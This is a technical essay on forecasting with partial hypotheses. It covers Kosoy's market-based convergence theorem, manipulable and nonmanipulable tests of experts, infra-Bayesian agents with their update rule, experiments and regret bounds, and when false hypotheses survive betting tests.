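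The bets must also be continuous, so the gambler shrinks them to zero as the forecast approaches the set. Kosoy gives each gambler a tolerance r₀. If the forecast's distance r from the set is greater than r₀, the gambler buys a payoff between −(r − r₀) and r − r₀, with an expected profit of at least r(r − r₀)/2. Otherwise the gambler doesn't bet. Each hypothesis has a series of gamblers with smaller and smaller tolerances.

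### How the market sets the price

Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to find a forecast for a whole sequence, because Forecaster can't find one by adjusting a single price between 0 and 1. Any forecast determines what the gamblers would buy, and therefore which sequences would pay them the most. The theorem shows that some forecast gives all its probability to sequences that pay the most when the gamblers bet against that forecast. At that forecast, the price of the gamblers' combined purchase equals the most it can pay, so together they can't make a profit.

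Suppose one gambler thinks each bit is 1 with probability 0.5 and another thinks the probability is 0.7. Each trades in proportion to their capital and to the gap between their own probability and the price. Forecaster only sets the price at which the first gambler sells as many tickets as the second buys, so the gamblers are in effect betting against each other. If they have equal capital, that price is 0.6. If the second gambler is right, money tends to flow to them from the first, and the price is 0.65 once they hold three quarters of the money.

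In this example, the price minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances from the two hypotheses. Minimizing a convex function like this is usually practical, whereas finding a fixed point can be very hard.

Since the gamblers' combined capital can't grow, no single gambler can profit much. In a simplified version, hypothesis number k has one gambler, who starts with 1/2ᵏ of the money and can't go into debt. The total never rises above 1, so gambler k can never hold more than 1, which is 2ᵏ times their starting capital.

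Kosoy's own accounting is more complicated, because a gambler may hold many unsettled bets on the distant future. A gambler for a true hypothesis might also go deeply into debt before recovering. Kosoy therefore runs copies of each gambler with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives less weight to those with larger budgets. A gambler whose debts stay bounded can then make only a bounded profit.

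### The convergence theorem

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of partial hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge to every hypothesis on the list that contains the true distribution. With probability 1, the distance between the forecast and any such hypothesis, both updated on the observations so far, tends to zero.

Several hypotheses on the list may be true at once, and the forecast converges to all of them. The true distribution itself doesn't have to be on the list, although the usual guarantees of Bayesian learning require it. Reality may even respond to the forecasts when choosing whatever M leaves open.

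The proof shows that a true hypothesis would make its gamblers infinitely rich if the forecast didn't converge. By the bounds on the bets, a gambler with a tolerance of 0.1 has an expected profit of at least 1/40 of the difference between the best and worst results of each bet. This advantage keeps their losses bounded with probability 1, and makes their profit infinite if the sizes of their bets have an infinite sum. Forecaster doesn't allow an infinite profit, so the bets must shrink to zero, and the forecast's distance from M can exceed 0.1 only by an amount that tends to zero. The same argument works for every smaller tolerance. To avoid overcommitting, each gambler waits until their earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones.

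The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also measures distance with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which is weaker than the total variation distance, in which Bayesian forecasts converge. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric compares expected values only for payoffs that vary gradually between similar sequences. Someone must choose a scale for similarity before learning starts, and that choice in effect determines how far ahead the forecast has to be reliable.

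In *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk 2024), Skeptic tests forecasts of the whole future by buying tickets on complete sequences and selling them at the next day's prices, so he doesn't have to wait for the outcome. He can also profit from Forecaster's unjustified changes of mind. Vovk shows that the usual ban on sure losses doesn't restrict how forecasts change from day to day, because Forecaster may have learned something that isn't in the record.

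### When every second bit is a copy

Kosoy's main example is the hypothesis that bits come in identical pairs. If we number the bits from 0, each odd-numbered bit copies the one before it, and the even-numbered bits can be anything. On every such sequence, the forecast probability of a match tends to 1, both for the current pair and for the pair any fixed number of places ahead.

The simplified accounts also give a bound for finite records when Forecaster predicts only the next bit. Suppose this hypothesis is tenth on the list, so its gambler starts with 1/1,024 of the money. The gambler stakes everything on a match if its price is at least 1/2, and otherwise buys two tickets per unit of capital. Whenever the forecast gives a match a probability of 1/2 or less, the gambler's capital at least doubles. This can happen at most ten times. Lower bounds on the capital's growth at other prices give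 the rest of the table.

| Forecast probability of a match | Most times it can occur |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 10 |
| 0.9 or less | 65 |
| 0.99 or less | 689 |

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives fast algorithms with guarantees for finite records. The user lists some features of the situation, and the algorithm keeps a running total of past errors for each, then finds the next forecast by binary search. For bounded features that vary continuously with the forecast, the average error on each feature after T rounds is at most a constant divided by √T, for every possible sequence.

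For the copied bits, one feature could mark the second bit of each pair that starts with 1, and another could mark the second bit of each pair that starts with 0. The algorithm then makes at most one mistake on the copies. But after the first round, it forecasts a 1 with certainty for the first bit of every pair, because neither feature covers that bit and the algorithm chooses 1 by default. No bettor limited to these two features could profit from those forecasts.

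### What happens to a false hypothesis

The limit on profits also applies to gamblers for false hypotheses. Many of them lose their budgets, and Kosoy's rule then stops them from betting, so they no longer influence the price. Others may keep betting forever without a large gain or loss, or stop because the forecast happens to satisfy their hypothesis. Forecaster never declares a hypothesis refuted, and the theorem doesn't require it to.

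With a suitable betting rule, however, an observer could tell from a gambler's capital that a hypothesis had been refuted. Suppose the market forecasts that the sensor will read 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475. A gambler for the sensor hypothesis could bet so that a 0 doubles their capital and any other reading multiplies it by 18/19. These factors are the reciprocals of those for the Skeptic who staked half his capital against 0. After 56 rounds without a 0, that Skeptic has multiplied his capital by 21, and the gambler has 1/21 of their starting capital left. The gambler's loss is therefore a refutation at level 21, with the market's forecast as the rival hypothesis.

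Kosoy's gamblers don't follow this rule, so losing their budget doesn't have that meaning. A gambler with a small budget can lose it in a few unlucky bets even if its hypothesis is true, while copies with larger budgets keep betting.

### Logical induction and the limits of computation

Kosoy adapted the construction from logical induction, a way of assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it, a market sets prices each day for arithmetical sentences while a slow deductive process reveals more and more theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader that runs in polynomial time and takes a bounded risk can make an unbounded profit.

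This one requirement has many consequences because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, a clever trader could exploit any pattern that a polynomial-time method can identify if the prices never came to reflect it. *Logical Induction* (2016) uses a similar argument to prove that prices converge. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The trader has to phase in its trades gradually as the price changes, because here too the trades must be continuous in the price.

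Kosoy replaces the theorems in logical induction with random observations, and the prices for individual sentences with a distribution over infinite sequences. Kosoy also ignores limits on computation, which are central to logical induction.

No computable forecaster can keep every computable gambler from getting rich. Some program can always produce a sequence that the forecaster predicts badly, and a gambler who runs the same program gets rich. A logical inductor avoids this problem because its traders must run in polynomial time, while the inductor itself may take much longer.

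*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil 2026) describes the same contest between traders and markets. For every computable trader who states exact positions, some computable price path makes every position lose. If a trader plans to hold one share and then short one, prices of 100, 90 and 99 cost them 19. For every computable price path that changes at every step, some computable trader profits at each step. Either side can win if it can work out the other's moves before choosing its own, but both sides can't do this at once.

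### Passing a test without knowing anything

If Forecaster can defeat Skeptic without knowing anything about Reality, surviving Skeptic's bets may not be evidence of knowledge. Suppose a test requires only that the average forecast match the share of 1s. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can pass by starting with 0 and then always predicting the previous bit, which keeps the gap between the average forecast and the share of 1s to at most 1/T after T rounds. On the sequence 010101…, this forecaster passes even though every forecast after the first gives probability 1 to the wrong bit.

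*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes the general problem. An expert, Bob, gives a tester, Alice, a theory that specifies a forecast after every possible history. Alice's test must be unlikely to reject the theory if it is true. The test is manipulable if Bob can choose his theory at random so that he is likely to pass no matter which sequence occurs.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that calibration tests can be manipulated. Sandroni and others, including Vovk and Shafer, extended this result to broad classes of prequential tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. Skeptic's bets in the basic game are tests of this kind.

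The reason is related to Frongillo's duality between betting prices and upper expectations. If Bob knew which distribution Reality would use, he could announce it and would probably pass. When the order of play makes no difference, he must also have a way to choose a theory at random that works without this knowledge.

Alice can't solve the problem with a penalty. Suppose she pays Bob 1 for a theory and fines him 10 if the test rejects it. If Bob knows nothing but can pass the test with probability 0.99 whatever the sequence, he still expects to gain at least 0.9, so he accepts the contract as a real expert would.

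How much evidence passing the test provides therefore depends on how freely the forecaster could adapt. The theory that a coin is fair gives the same forecast after every history, so it can't compensate for past errors, and surviving many well-chosen bets is evidence for it. The same is true of the claim about the odd-numbered bits in the running example. By contrast, Kosoy's forecaster is constructed to survive its gamblers whether or not any hypothesis on the list is true. It learns only if the list contains a true and informative hypothesis. Perdomo and Recht similarly note that their algorithms' forecasts are only as good as the baseline they are compared with.

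Olszewski and Sandroni accept that manipulability is useful to someone who wants forecasts with a particular property, such as calibration, but it is a problem for someone who wants to find out whether an expert knows anything. Even a real expert can exploit a calibration test. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study how far an expert who knows the true process can slant her forecasts and still pass, when she has a stake in the decisions people base on them.

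### Tests that escape

Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that isn't manipulable. Alice first fixes a list of infinite sequences that covers every possible finite beginning. Around each listed sequence, she takes a neighbourhood of all sequences that share a certain beginning with it. She makes this beginning long enough that Bob's theory gives the neighbourhood, excluding the listed sequence, a tiny probability. She repeats this with smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, so that their total probability, excluding the listed sequences, tends to zero. She rejects the theory if the observed sequence isn't on the list but falls into some neighbourhood at every stage.

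A true theory fails this test with probability zero. But however Bob randomizes, there is a topologically large set of sequences on which he is certain to fail. To construct the neighbourhoods, Alice needs the theory's forecasts after histories that never occurred, so the test isn't prequential and she can't apply it to someone who only announces a forecast each day.

A topologically large set can still have a very small probability. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, for any finite collection of distributions and any test that rarely rejects the truth, Bob can randomize so that he is likely to pass on a set of sequences that has probability close to 1 under each of those distributions. If Alice has only a few theories about how the data will arise, she should expect an ignorant Bob to pass.

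*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) instead restricts the theories Bob may propose. If the true process is exchangeable, a test that uses only the outcomes and the announced forecasts can accept the truth and still resist manipulation. The paper also mentions prequential tests that work for all theories, but their existence depends on the axiom of choice and they aren't Borel sets, the kind of set probability theory ordinarily uses.

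Restricting the theories doesn't always prevent manipulation. The same paper notes that many of the manipulability results still hold for convex and compact sets of theories if every failure must occur after finitely many observations. Credal sets over sequences of bits are convex and compact, and if a rule rejects a theory once Skeptic's capital reaches c, any rejection occurs after finitely many observations.

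## When a partial hypothesis is true in infra-Bayesian theory

Kosoy's forecasting theorem concerns a learner that only predicts. Infra-Bayesian theory, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, applies partial hypotheses to an agent that also acts. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent is guaranteed a certain level of performance, even though the hypothesis leaves much of the world unspecified. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a remedy for learners whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Its authors no longer recommend it to newcomers because the notation is obsolete.

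### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses, each of which describes the environment completely. If the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, however small, the prior has a grain of truth and the problem is realizable. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that the learner's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, as long as the learner keeps following the same policy. Without a grain of truth, the theorem does not apply, and the predictions may never become accurate.

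Realizability fails when the world is more complex than the learner, and it can fail even in a simple game. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Bob learns with such a strategy, Alice's assumption about Bob is false.

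A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can identify something it can't compute. Suppose a function gives, for every graph, either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute for large graphs. But a learner can find out which one the function gives by asking about a graph of n points that are all connected to each other, because the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. So the objection is correct about learning in general, but it doesn't make realizability plausible for agents in the real world.

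### Causal laws and their truth condition

A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories of actions and observations. If we know only that the environment belongs to some set, each policy has a set of possible distributions. A causal law assigns a credal set of this kind to each policy. The law is true if, for every policy the agent could follow, the distribution determined by that policy and the actual environment belongs to the policy's credal set.

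In Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis about repeated decisions assigns each action a credal set of distributions over the next observation. The hypothesis is true if, after every history and for every action, the actual distribution belongs to that action's set. The actual distribution may be a different member of the set each round, and may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

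Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, which actually pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. The table lists four laws about the levers and, for each, the average reward per round that an agent could secure if it knew that law.

| Law | True? | Reward the agent can secure |
|---|---|---|
| Anything can happen | Yes | 0 |
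| Lever 1 pays with probability 0.3 to 0.7, lever 2 with 0.4 to 0.8 | Yes | 0.4, from lever 2 |
| Lever 2 pays with probability at least 0.55 | Yes | 0.55, from lever 2 |
| Lever 1 pays with probability at least 0.8 | No | 0.8, from lever 1 |

The law that allows everything corresponds to the vacuous model, so it is always true but guarantees nothing. Kosoy describes a useful law as a coarsening of the truth. The exact truth lies outside the agent's class of hypotheses, but the class probably contains some non-trivial law that the truth satisfies. One can construct such a class by replacing each hypothesis that is too complex to use with a simpler law that contains it.

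### What a true law guarantees

Let L be the agent's total loss, with later losses discounted. The worst-case expected loss of a policy under a law is the largest expected value of L over the credal set that the law assigns to the policy. The infra-regret is the difference between this number and the smallest worst-case expected loss that any policy achieves under the same law. If the law is true, then

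actual expected loss ≤ worst-case expected loss = best loss that any policy can guarantee + infra-regret.

The inequality holds because the actual distribution belongs to the set over which we took the maximum. Only this step requires the law to be true.

The agent doesn't know which laws are true, so it needs a policy with low infra-regret under all of them. A class of laws is learnable if there are policies whose infra-regret under every law in the class tends to zero as the agent gives increasing weight to the distant future. In that limit, whenever some law in a learnable class is true, the agent does about as well as someone who knew that law from the start. If several laws are true, it does about as well as the most favourable one allows. In the lever example, its average reward is at least about 0.55.

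Some classes are not learnable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, both of which lock behind it. Under one law, the left door leads to a loss of 0 forever and the right door to a loss of 1 forever, while under the other law the losses are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses, it gets a loss of 1 forever under one of the laws.

If a learnable class is countable, the agent doesn't need a specially designed policy to learn it. The agent can give each law a positive prior weight and choose the policy with the lowest weighted average of worst-case losses. Since infra-regret is never negative, the infra-regret under any one law is at most the weighted average infra-regret divided by that law's weight. The average tends to zero because the class is learnable, so the infra-regret under each law does too.

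### The dispute over the worst case

Critics have asked why the agent should prepare for the worst member of a credal set. The formal results don't seem to depend on risk aversion, and a rule based on the best case might work just as well.

Kosoy answers that only the worst case gives a guarantee. Suppose the law is that lever 1 pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and lever 2 with probability between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that assumes the best case pulls lever 1, expecting it to pay with probability 0.9, but the law can be true while lever 1 pays with probability only 0.3. An agent that assumes the worst case pulls lever 2, which pays with probability at least 0.5 in every environment the law allows.

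Planning for the worst case can also protect the agent from an opponent who knows more. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. The agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. An agent who assumes that the choice of question doesn't depend on the answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega knows the answers and can predict the bets. If the agent always bets on yes and the answers are independent, Omega can find a question with the answer no three times out of four, and the agent loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. A credal set that leaves Omega's choice open includes this possibility, so an agent who plans for the worst case declines to bet.

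An agent with a coin that Omega couldn't predict could bet at random and still gain 5 cents on average. But the theory treats any random number generator as part of the environment, which may bias its output, so it doesn't assume that such a coin exists.

Kosoy also cites an unpublished theorem that nearly any guarantee one might want from a policy can be written as a worst-case guarantee under a suitable law. For example, minimizing the largest possible regret reduces to a worst-case rule if the hypotheses may depend on the loss function.

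I think this answers the question for someone who wants guarantees, but it doesn't show that guarantees are all an agent should want. In the running example, suppose the agent suspects that the even-numbered bits are more often 1 than 0. If its only law leaves these bits open, it will refuse even a very favourable bet on them. To act on its suspicion, the agent has to add a law that includes that suspicion.

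Disasters that the agent can't influence raise a related worry. Suppose a meteor may destroy everything. If the credal set includes the meteor, every policy has the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. If the meteor instead belongs to a separate law with a prior weight of 5%, that law adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent's choice can therefore depend on how it divides its uncertainty between prior weights and credal sets.

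### Updating on an observation

Updating a credal set by conditioning every member on what the agent observes can make the agent abandon its own plans. Suppose the credal set contains two distributions, A and B, along with their mixtures. An event E has probability 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. If E happens, the agent chooses between a bold action, which yields 0.9 under A and 0 under B, and a cautious action, which yields 0.5 under A and 1 under B. If E doesn't happen, the agent gets 1.

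Before the event, the plan to be bold is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 under A and 0.99 under B. The plan to be cautious is worth 0.75 under A and 1 under B. The worst cases are 0.95 and 0.75, so the agent plans to be bold. But if it conditions A and B separately after E happens, the worst cases are 0 for the bold action and 0.5 for the cautious one, so it switches to the cautious action even though its plan already accounted for E.

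The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping two things that conditioning discards. The agent removes the histories that the observation rules out but doesn't rescale what is left, so A keeps a total weight of 0.5 and B a total weight of 0.01. It also adds a constant to each, equal to the expected payoff from the histories it has just removed. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the rule as

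(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is the constant, which starts at 0. L is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and g is the payoff. The value of an action is the smallest result over all the pairs. The table shows the calculation for two different payoffs on the branch that didn't happen.

| Payoff without E | Action after E | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
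|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bold | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Cautious | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0 | Bold | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Cautious | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first two rows, the values are the same as before the event, so the agent keeps to its plan. B hardly matters, because under B the agent was almost certain to get 1 anyway. In the last two rows, the agent follows B, even though E was 50 times as probable under A. If B is right, the agent could gain something only if E happened, which had a 1% chance, and the wrong choice now would waste that chance.

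The last step rescales everything so that a constant payoff of 0 again has the value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has the value 1. The agent subtracts the worst-case value of a payoff of 0 after E, then divides by the difference between the worst-case values of payoffs of 1 and 0. If the payoff without E is 1, the worst-case value is 1 for a payoff of 1 after E and 0.5 for a payoff of 0. A then has a weight of 1 and a constant of 0, so it is an ordinary probability distribution again, while B has a weight of 0.02 and a constant of 0.98. The rescaling doesn't change which action is best.

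The same divisor determines how a whole law gains or loses weight relative to its rivals. If the agent has a prior over several laws, it multiplies each law's weight by

(worst-case value of 1 after E) − (worst-case value of 0 after E),

with the payoff g on the other branch in both terms. If the law contains a single distribution, this is the probability of E, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. For a larger set, it depends on g. If the other branch pays 1, the factor is the upper probability of E, and if it pays 0, the factor is the lower probability.

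The law for the faulty sensor gives a reading of 0 a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. Its rival gives each of the three readings a probability of 1/3, and both laws start with a weight of 50%. After a reading of 0, the weight of the sensor law rises to 71% if the agent would have had a payoff of 1 after any other reading, but falls to 23% if that payoff would have been 0, even though the data and the hypotheses are the same. The update multiplies the sensor law's weight by its upper probability, 0.8, in the first case and by its lower probability, 0.1, in the second, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%. Only the first case agrees with Cournot's principle, which uses the upper probability.

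The dependence on utility makes more sense if these weights measure how much the agent's choices after E can still affect the worst case under each law, since it would be strange in a measure of evidence. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesian theory is new mainly because it combines such ideas with the theory of learning agents.

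### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agents, for problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. As a check, they gave an agent a single distribution instead of a set of distributions. In four tests with two levers, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

They then tested the second law from the table of levers, under which lever 1 pays with probability 0.3 to 0.7 and lever 2 with probability 0.4 to 0.8, and the probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It does so even if lever 1 has paid more for a long time, because an adversary could lower lever 1's probability to 0.3 once the agent switches. If the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent earns 0.3 less per round than someone who knows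 them. Its infra-regret is still zero, since no policy can guarantee more than 0.4 under this law. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also favour lever 2.

In another experiment, one lever pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but in risky worlds the better lever occasionally costs 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers the worse of the two cases. The table shows results for agents that always choose the action that currently looks best. Regret is relative to someone who knows the true world.

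| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but when nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The regret figures imply an average loss of 9.6 per pull of the trapped lever, so a Bayesian who knows which lever gives a reward more often would avoid the trapped one if the probability of a risky world were above 4%. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a prior that almost ignores the risk, but a moderately cautious prior would probably have been enough to avoid the disaster.

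Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds are still linear, so the loss can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. To do better, an agent needs a learnable class of laws.

### How fast an agent can learn

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves the first such bounds for what it calls imprecise bandits. In each round the agent picks an arm, such as a lever or a medical treatment, and sees an outcome from the credal set for that arm. The main theorem makes four assumptions:

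- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm.
- These restrictions are equations, so the allowed averages form a flat slice through the space of outcomes.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too quickly.
- A finite number of unknown parameters determines the equations, which depend on them linearly.

Under these assumptions, infra-regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average infra-regret per round therefore falls to about a tenth when N increases a hundredfold. If the gap between the best arm and the others is large enough, infra-regret grows only logarithmically in N.

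One of Kosoy's examples resembles the running example. Each month, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient with three symptoms. The probability of symptom A depends on the doses and an unknown feature of the patient. The probability of symptom C depends on the doses, which of the other symptoms are present, and four more unknown numbers. Symptom B is unpredictable and may depend on the patient's whole history. The theorem applies because the hypothesis fixes some probabilities given what came before and leaves the others unspecified.

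The full bound is proportional to R·D²·W^(5/6)·√N/S, where D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of independent equations. R measures how large the parameters are, and S measures how sharply the slice of allowed averages cuts through the boundary of the space of outcomes. S is close to zero if the slice barely touches that space. Kosoy shows that some dependence on S is unavoidable. In one family of problems with d-dimensional arms, the regret grows at least like N^((d−3)/(d−1)) as S approaches zero. The exponent is 0.8 for d = 11 and 0.98 for d = 101, where the agent hardly learns.

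In this limit the hypotheses become inequalities, so the second assumption is hard to drop. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hypotheses like the one about the sensor, in which each probability is at least 0.1.

Appel and Kosoy reduce the dependence on the dimension from D² to D and extend the theory to problems in which each round is an episode with many steps. Their bound for such episodes also grows like the square root of the number of episodes T, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). After a million episodes, ignoring the other factors, the square root is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

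The algorithm learns through a prediction market like the one in Kosoy's forecasting theorem, with a bettor for each hypothesis. If the number of hypotheses is finite, this gives an explicit bound that the forecasting theorem lacks. With 1,000 hypotheses, for example, there is a 99% probability that the squared Hellinger distances between the estimates and any true hypothesis add up to at most ln(200,000), or about 12.2, however many rounds there are. The Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 1.

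An agent can still make poor choices when its estimates agree with a true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm whose reward, according to a true hypothesis, is at least 0.7. The actual reward is 0.8, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to gain by betting against the prediction, and the agent may keep choosing the arm because it overestimates the reward. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the estimates are too high.

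Kosoy and Pathak give the first algorithm that combines regret of order √T over T rounds with a running time that grows polynomially. They assume that the arms and the possible outcomes form balls, the reward is linear, and the hypotheses are linear equations. No algorithm can improve on √T here except by logarithmic factors. They originally had a bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

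Their learner records which combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen, and chooses the arm that looks best given what it knows. It changes its estimate only when the outcomes don't fit, which happens a logarithmic number of times. It may never identify the true law, because the environment may produce only some of the outcomes the law allows. This does no harm, because the learner doesn't need to know about possibilities that never occur.

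Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite set. Credal sets for bits and sensor readings have this form, so an efficient algorithm for them would need some further structure. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that knows the true law can't efficiently work out the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which an agent that knows the law can easily find the best arm, but learning is computationally hard.

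## Where being true and surviving bets come apart

An infra-Bayesian agent's guarantee holds if one of its laws is true, but the agent can't look up which laws are true. People can check only the record of observations and how much money a bettor would have made from it. Hypotheses that survive bets are often true, although some false hypotheses survive and some true ones don't.

Bad luck can refute a true hypothesis. The probability of this at level c is at most 1/c by Ville's inequality, so the tester can control the risk by choosing c. No similar limit applies to the survival of a false hypothesis, and how long it survives depends on what it gets wrong.

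### Errors that bettors can't exploit for long

Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair on every toss, but the first toss actually lands heads with probability 0.9 and only the later tosses are fair. A bettor can at most double their money on the first toss. After that every bet is fair, so any further growth is luck. An event's true probability is at most 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times its probability under the hypothesis. The chance of ever refuting this false hypothesis at level 20 is therefore at most 9%, compared with at most 5% if it were true.

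In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani worked out when the errors of such a model add up. His result covers two models of independent tosses that allow the same results for each toss. *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures* (2021) describes the two models as either equivalent or mutually singular. Equivalent models assign probability zero to the same events. If the models are mutually singular, some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other.

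*A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures* (2024) gives Kakutani's criterion for whether two models of a sequence of coin tosses are equivalent or singular. If heads has probability p on some toss under one model and q under the other, the affinity of the two forecasts is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)), which is 1 if p = q and less than 1 otherwise. The models are equivalent if the product of the affinities over all tosses is above zero, and singular if it is zero.

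By Ville's theorem, as stated in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy becomes infinitely rich whenever the event happens. So if the truth and the hypothesis are singular, some strategy is practically certain to expose the error by becoming infinitely rich. If they are equivalent, every strategy's capital stays bounded with probability 1.

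The table shows how a tester who knows the true probabilities would typically do betting against the fair-coin hypothesis. "Typically" means that the figures come from the expected logarithm of the tester's capital.

| True probability of heads on toss i | Tosses to multiply capital by 20 | Tosses to multiply it by 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on toss 1, then 0.5 | Never (levels off near 1.4) | Never |
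| 1/2 + 1/(i + 2) | Never (levels off near 2.3) | Never |
| 1/2 + 1/(2√(i + 1)) | 540 | 540 million |
| Always 0.51 | 15,000 | 50,000 |

In the third row, testing is certain in theory to expose the error, but each further tenfold gain takes about a hundred times as many tosses. A hypothesis with that kind of error could easily go unrefuted within the lifetime of anyone testing it.

Kakutani's all-or-nothing result depends on independence. Suppose toss 1 is fair, and each later toss has probability 0.6 of heads if toss 1 lands heads but is fair if toss 1 lands tails. The fair-coin hypothesis is false, but a tester can get rich by betting against it only if toss 1 lands heads, which happens half the time.

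A more general criterion uses absolute continuity. The truth is absolutely continuous with respect to a hypothesis if every event with probability zero under the hypothesis also has probability zero in reality. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) gives a version of a classical theorem for sequences of bits when both distributions give every finite beginning a positive probability. Absolute continuity holds exactly when the squared Hellinger distance between the hypothesis's forecast for the next bit and the true probability, summed over all steps, is finite with probability 1. In the example, the sum is 0 after tails and infinite after heads.

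Absolute continuity also determines whether the forecasts eventually become accurate. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to a hypothesis, the hypothesis's updated forecasts for the entire future approach the true probabilities. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that the condition is also essentially necessary. So if a false hypothesis gives no bettor any chance of unlimited wealth, its forecasts eventually become accurate.

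That is reassuring for someone who will be forecasting for a long time, but it doesn't help someone with a single decision to make about the first toss. They would lose 0.40 on average for every ticket on heads they sold at 0.50.

Pomatto and colleagues also connect merging with the problem of ignorant experts who try to pass a test. They start from a broad class of opinions, some of which break the usual rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. If experts may announce any opinion in this class, a bluffer can probably pass any test that rarely rejects an honest expert. But if experts may announce only opinions for which the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion holds, there is a test that every bluffing strategy is certain to fail on some finite record.

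### Errors that repeat

An error that recurs unchanged with every observation can't stay hidden, though one that occurs once or fades away can. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for P against Pᶜ*, study independent draws from a single unknown distribution, where the hypothesis is a set of possible distributions. They prove that if the set is compact, a single test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α and eventually rejects a false one with probability 1, whichever distribution outside the set produced the data.

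The test covers everything outside the set with a countable list of small neighbourhoods, each at a positive distance from the set. Each neighbourhood gets its own share of α and its own minimum number of observations. The test rejects if the observed frequencies fall into a neighbourhood after that minimum. For the hypothesis that a coin's bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, the test eventually detects any other bias. This can take a long time, since even a tester who knew that the bias was 0.61 would typically need about 14,000 tosses to multiply their capital by 20.

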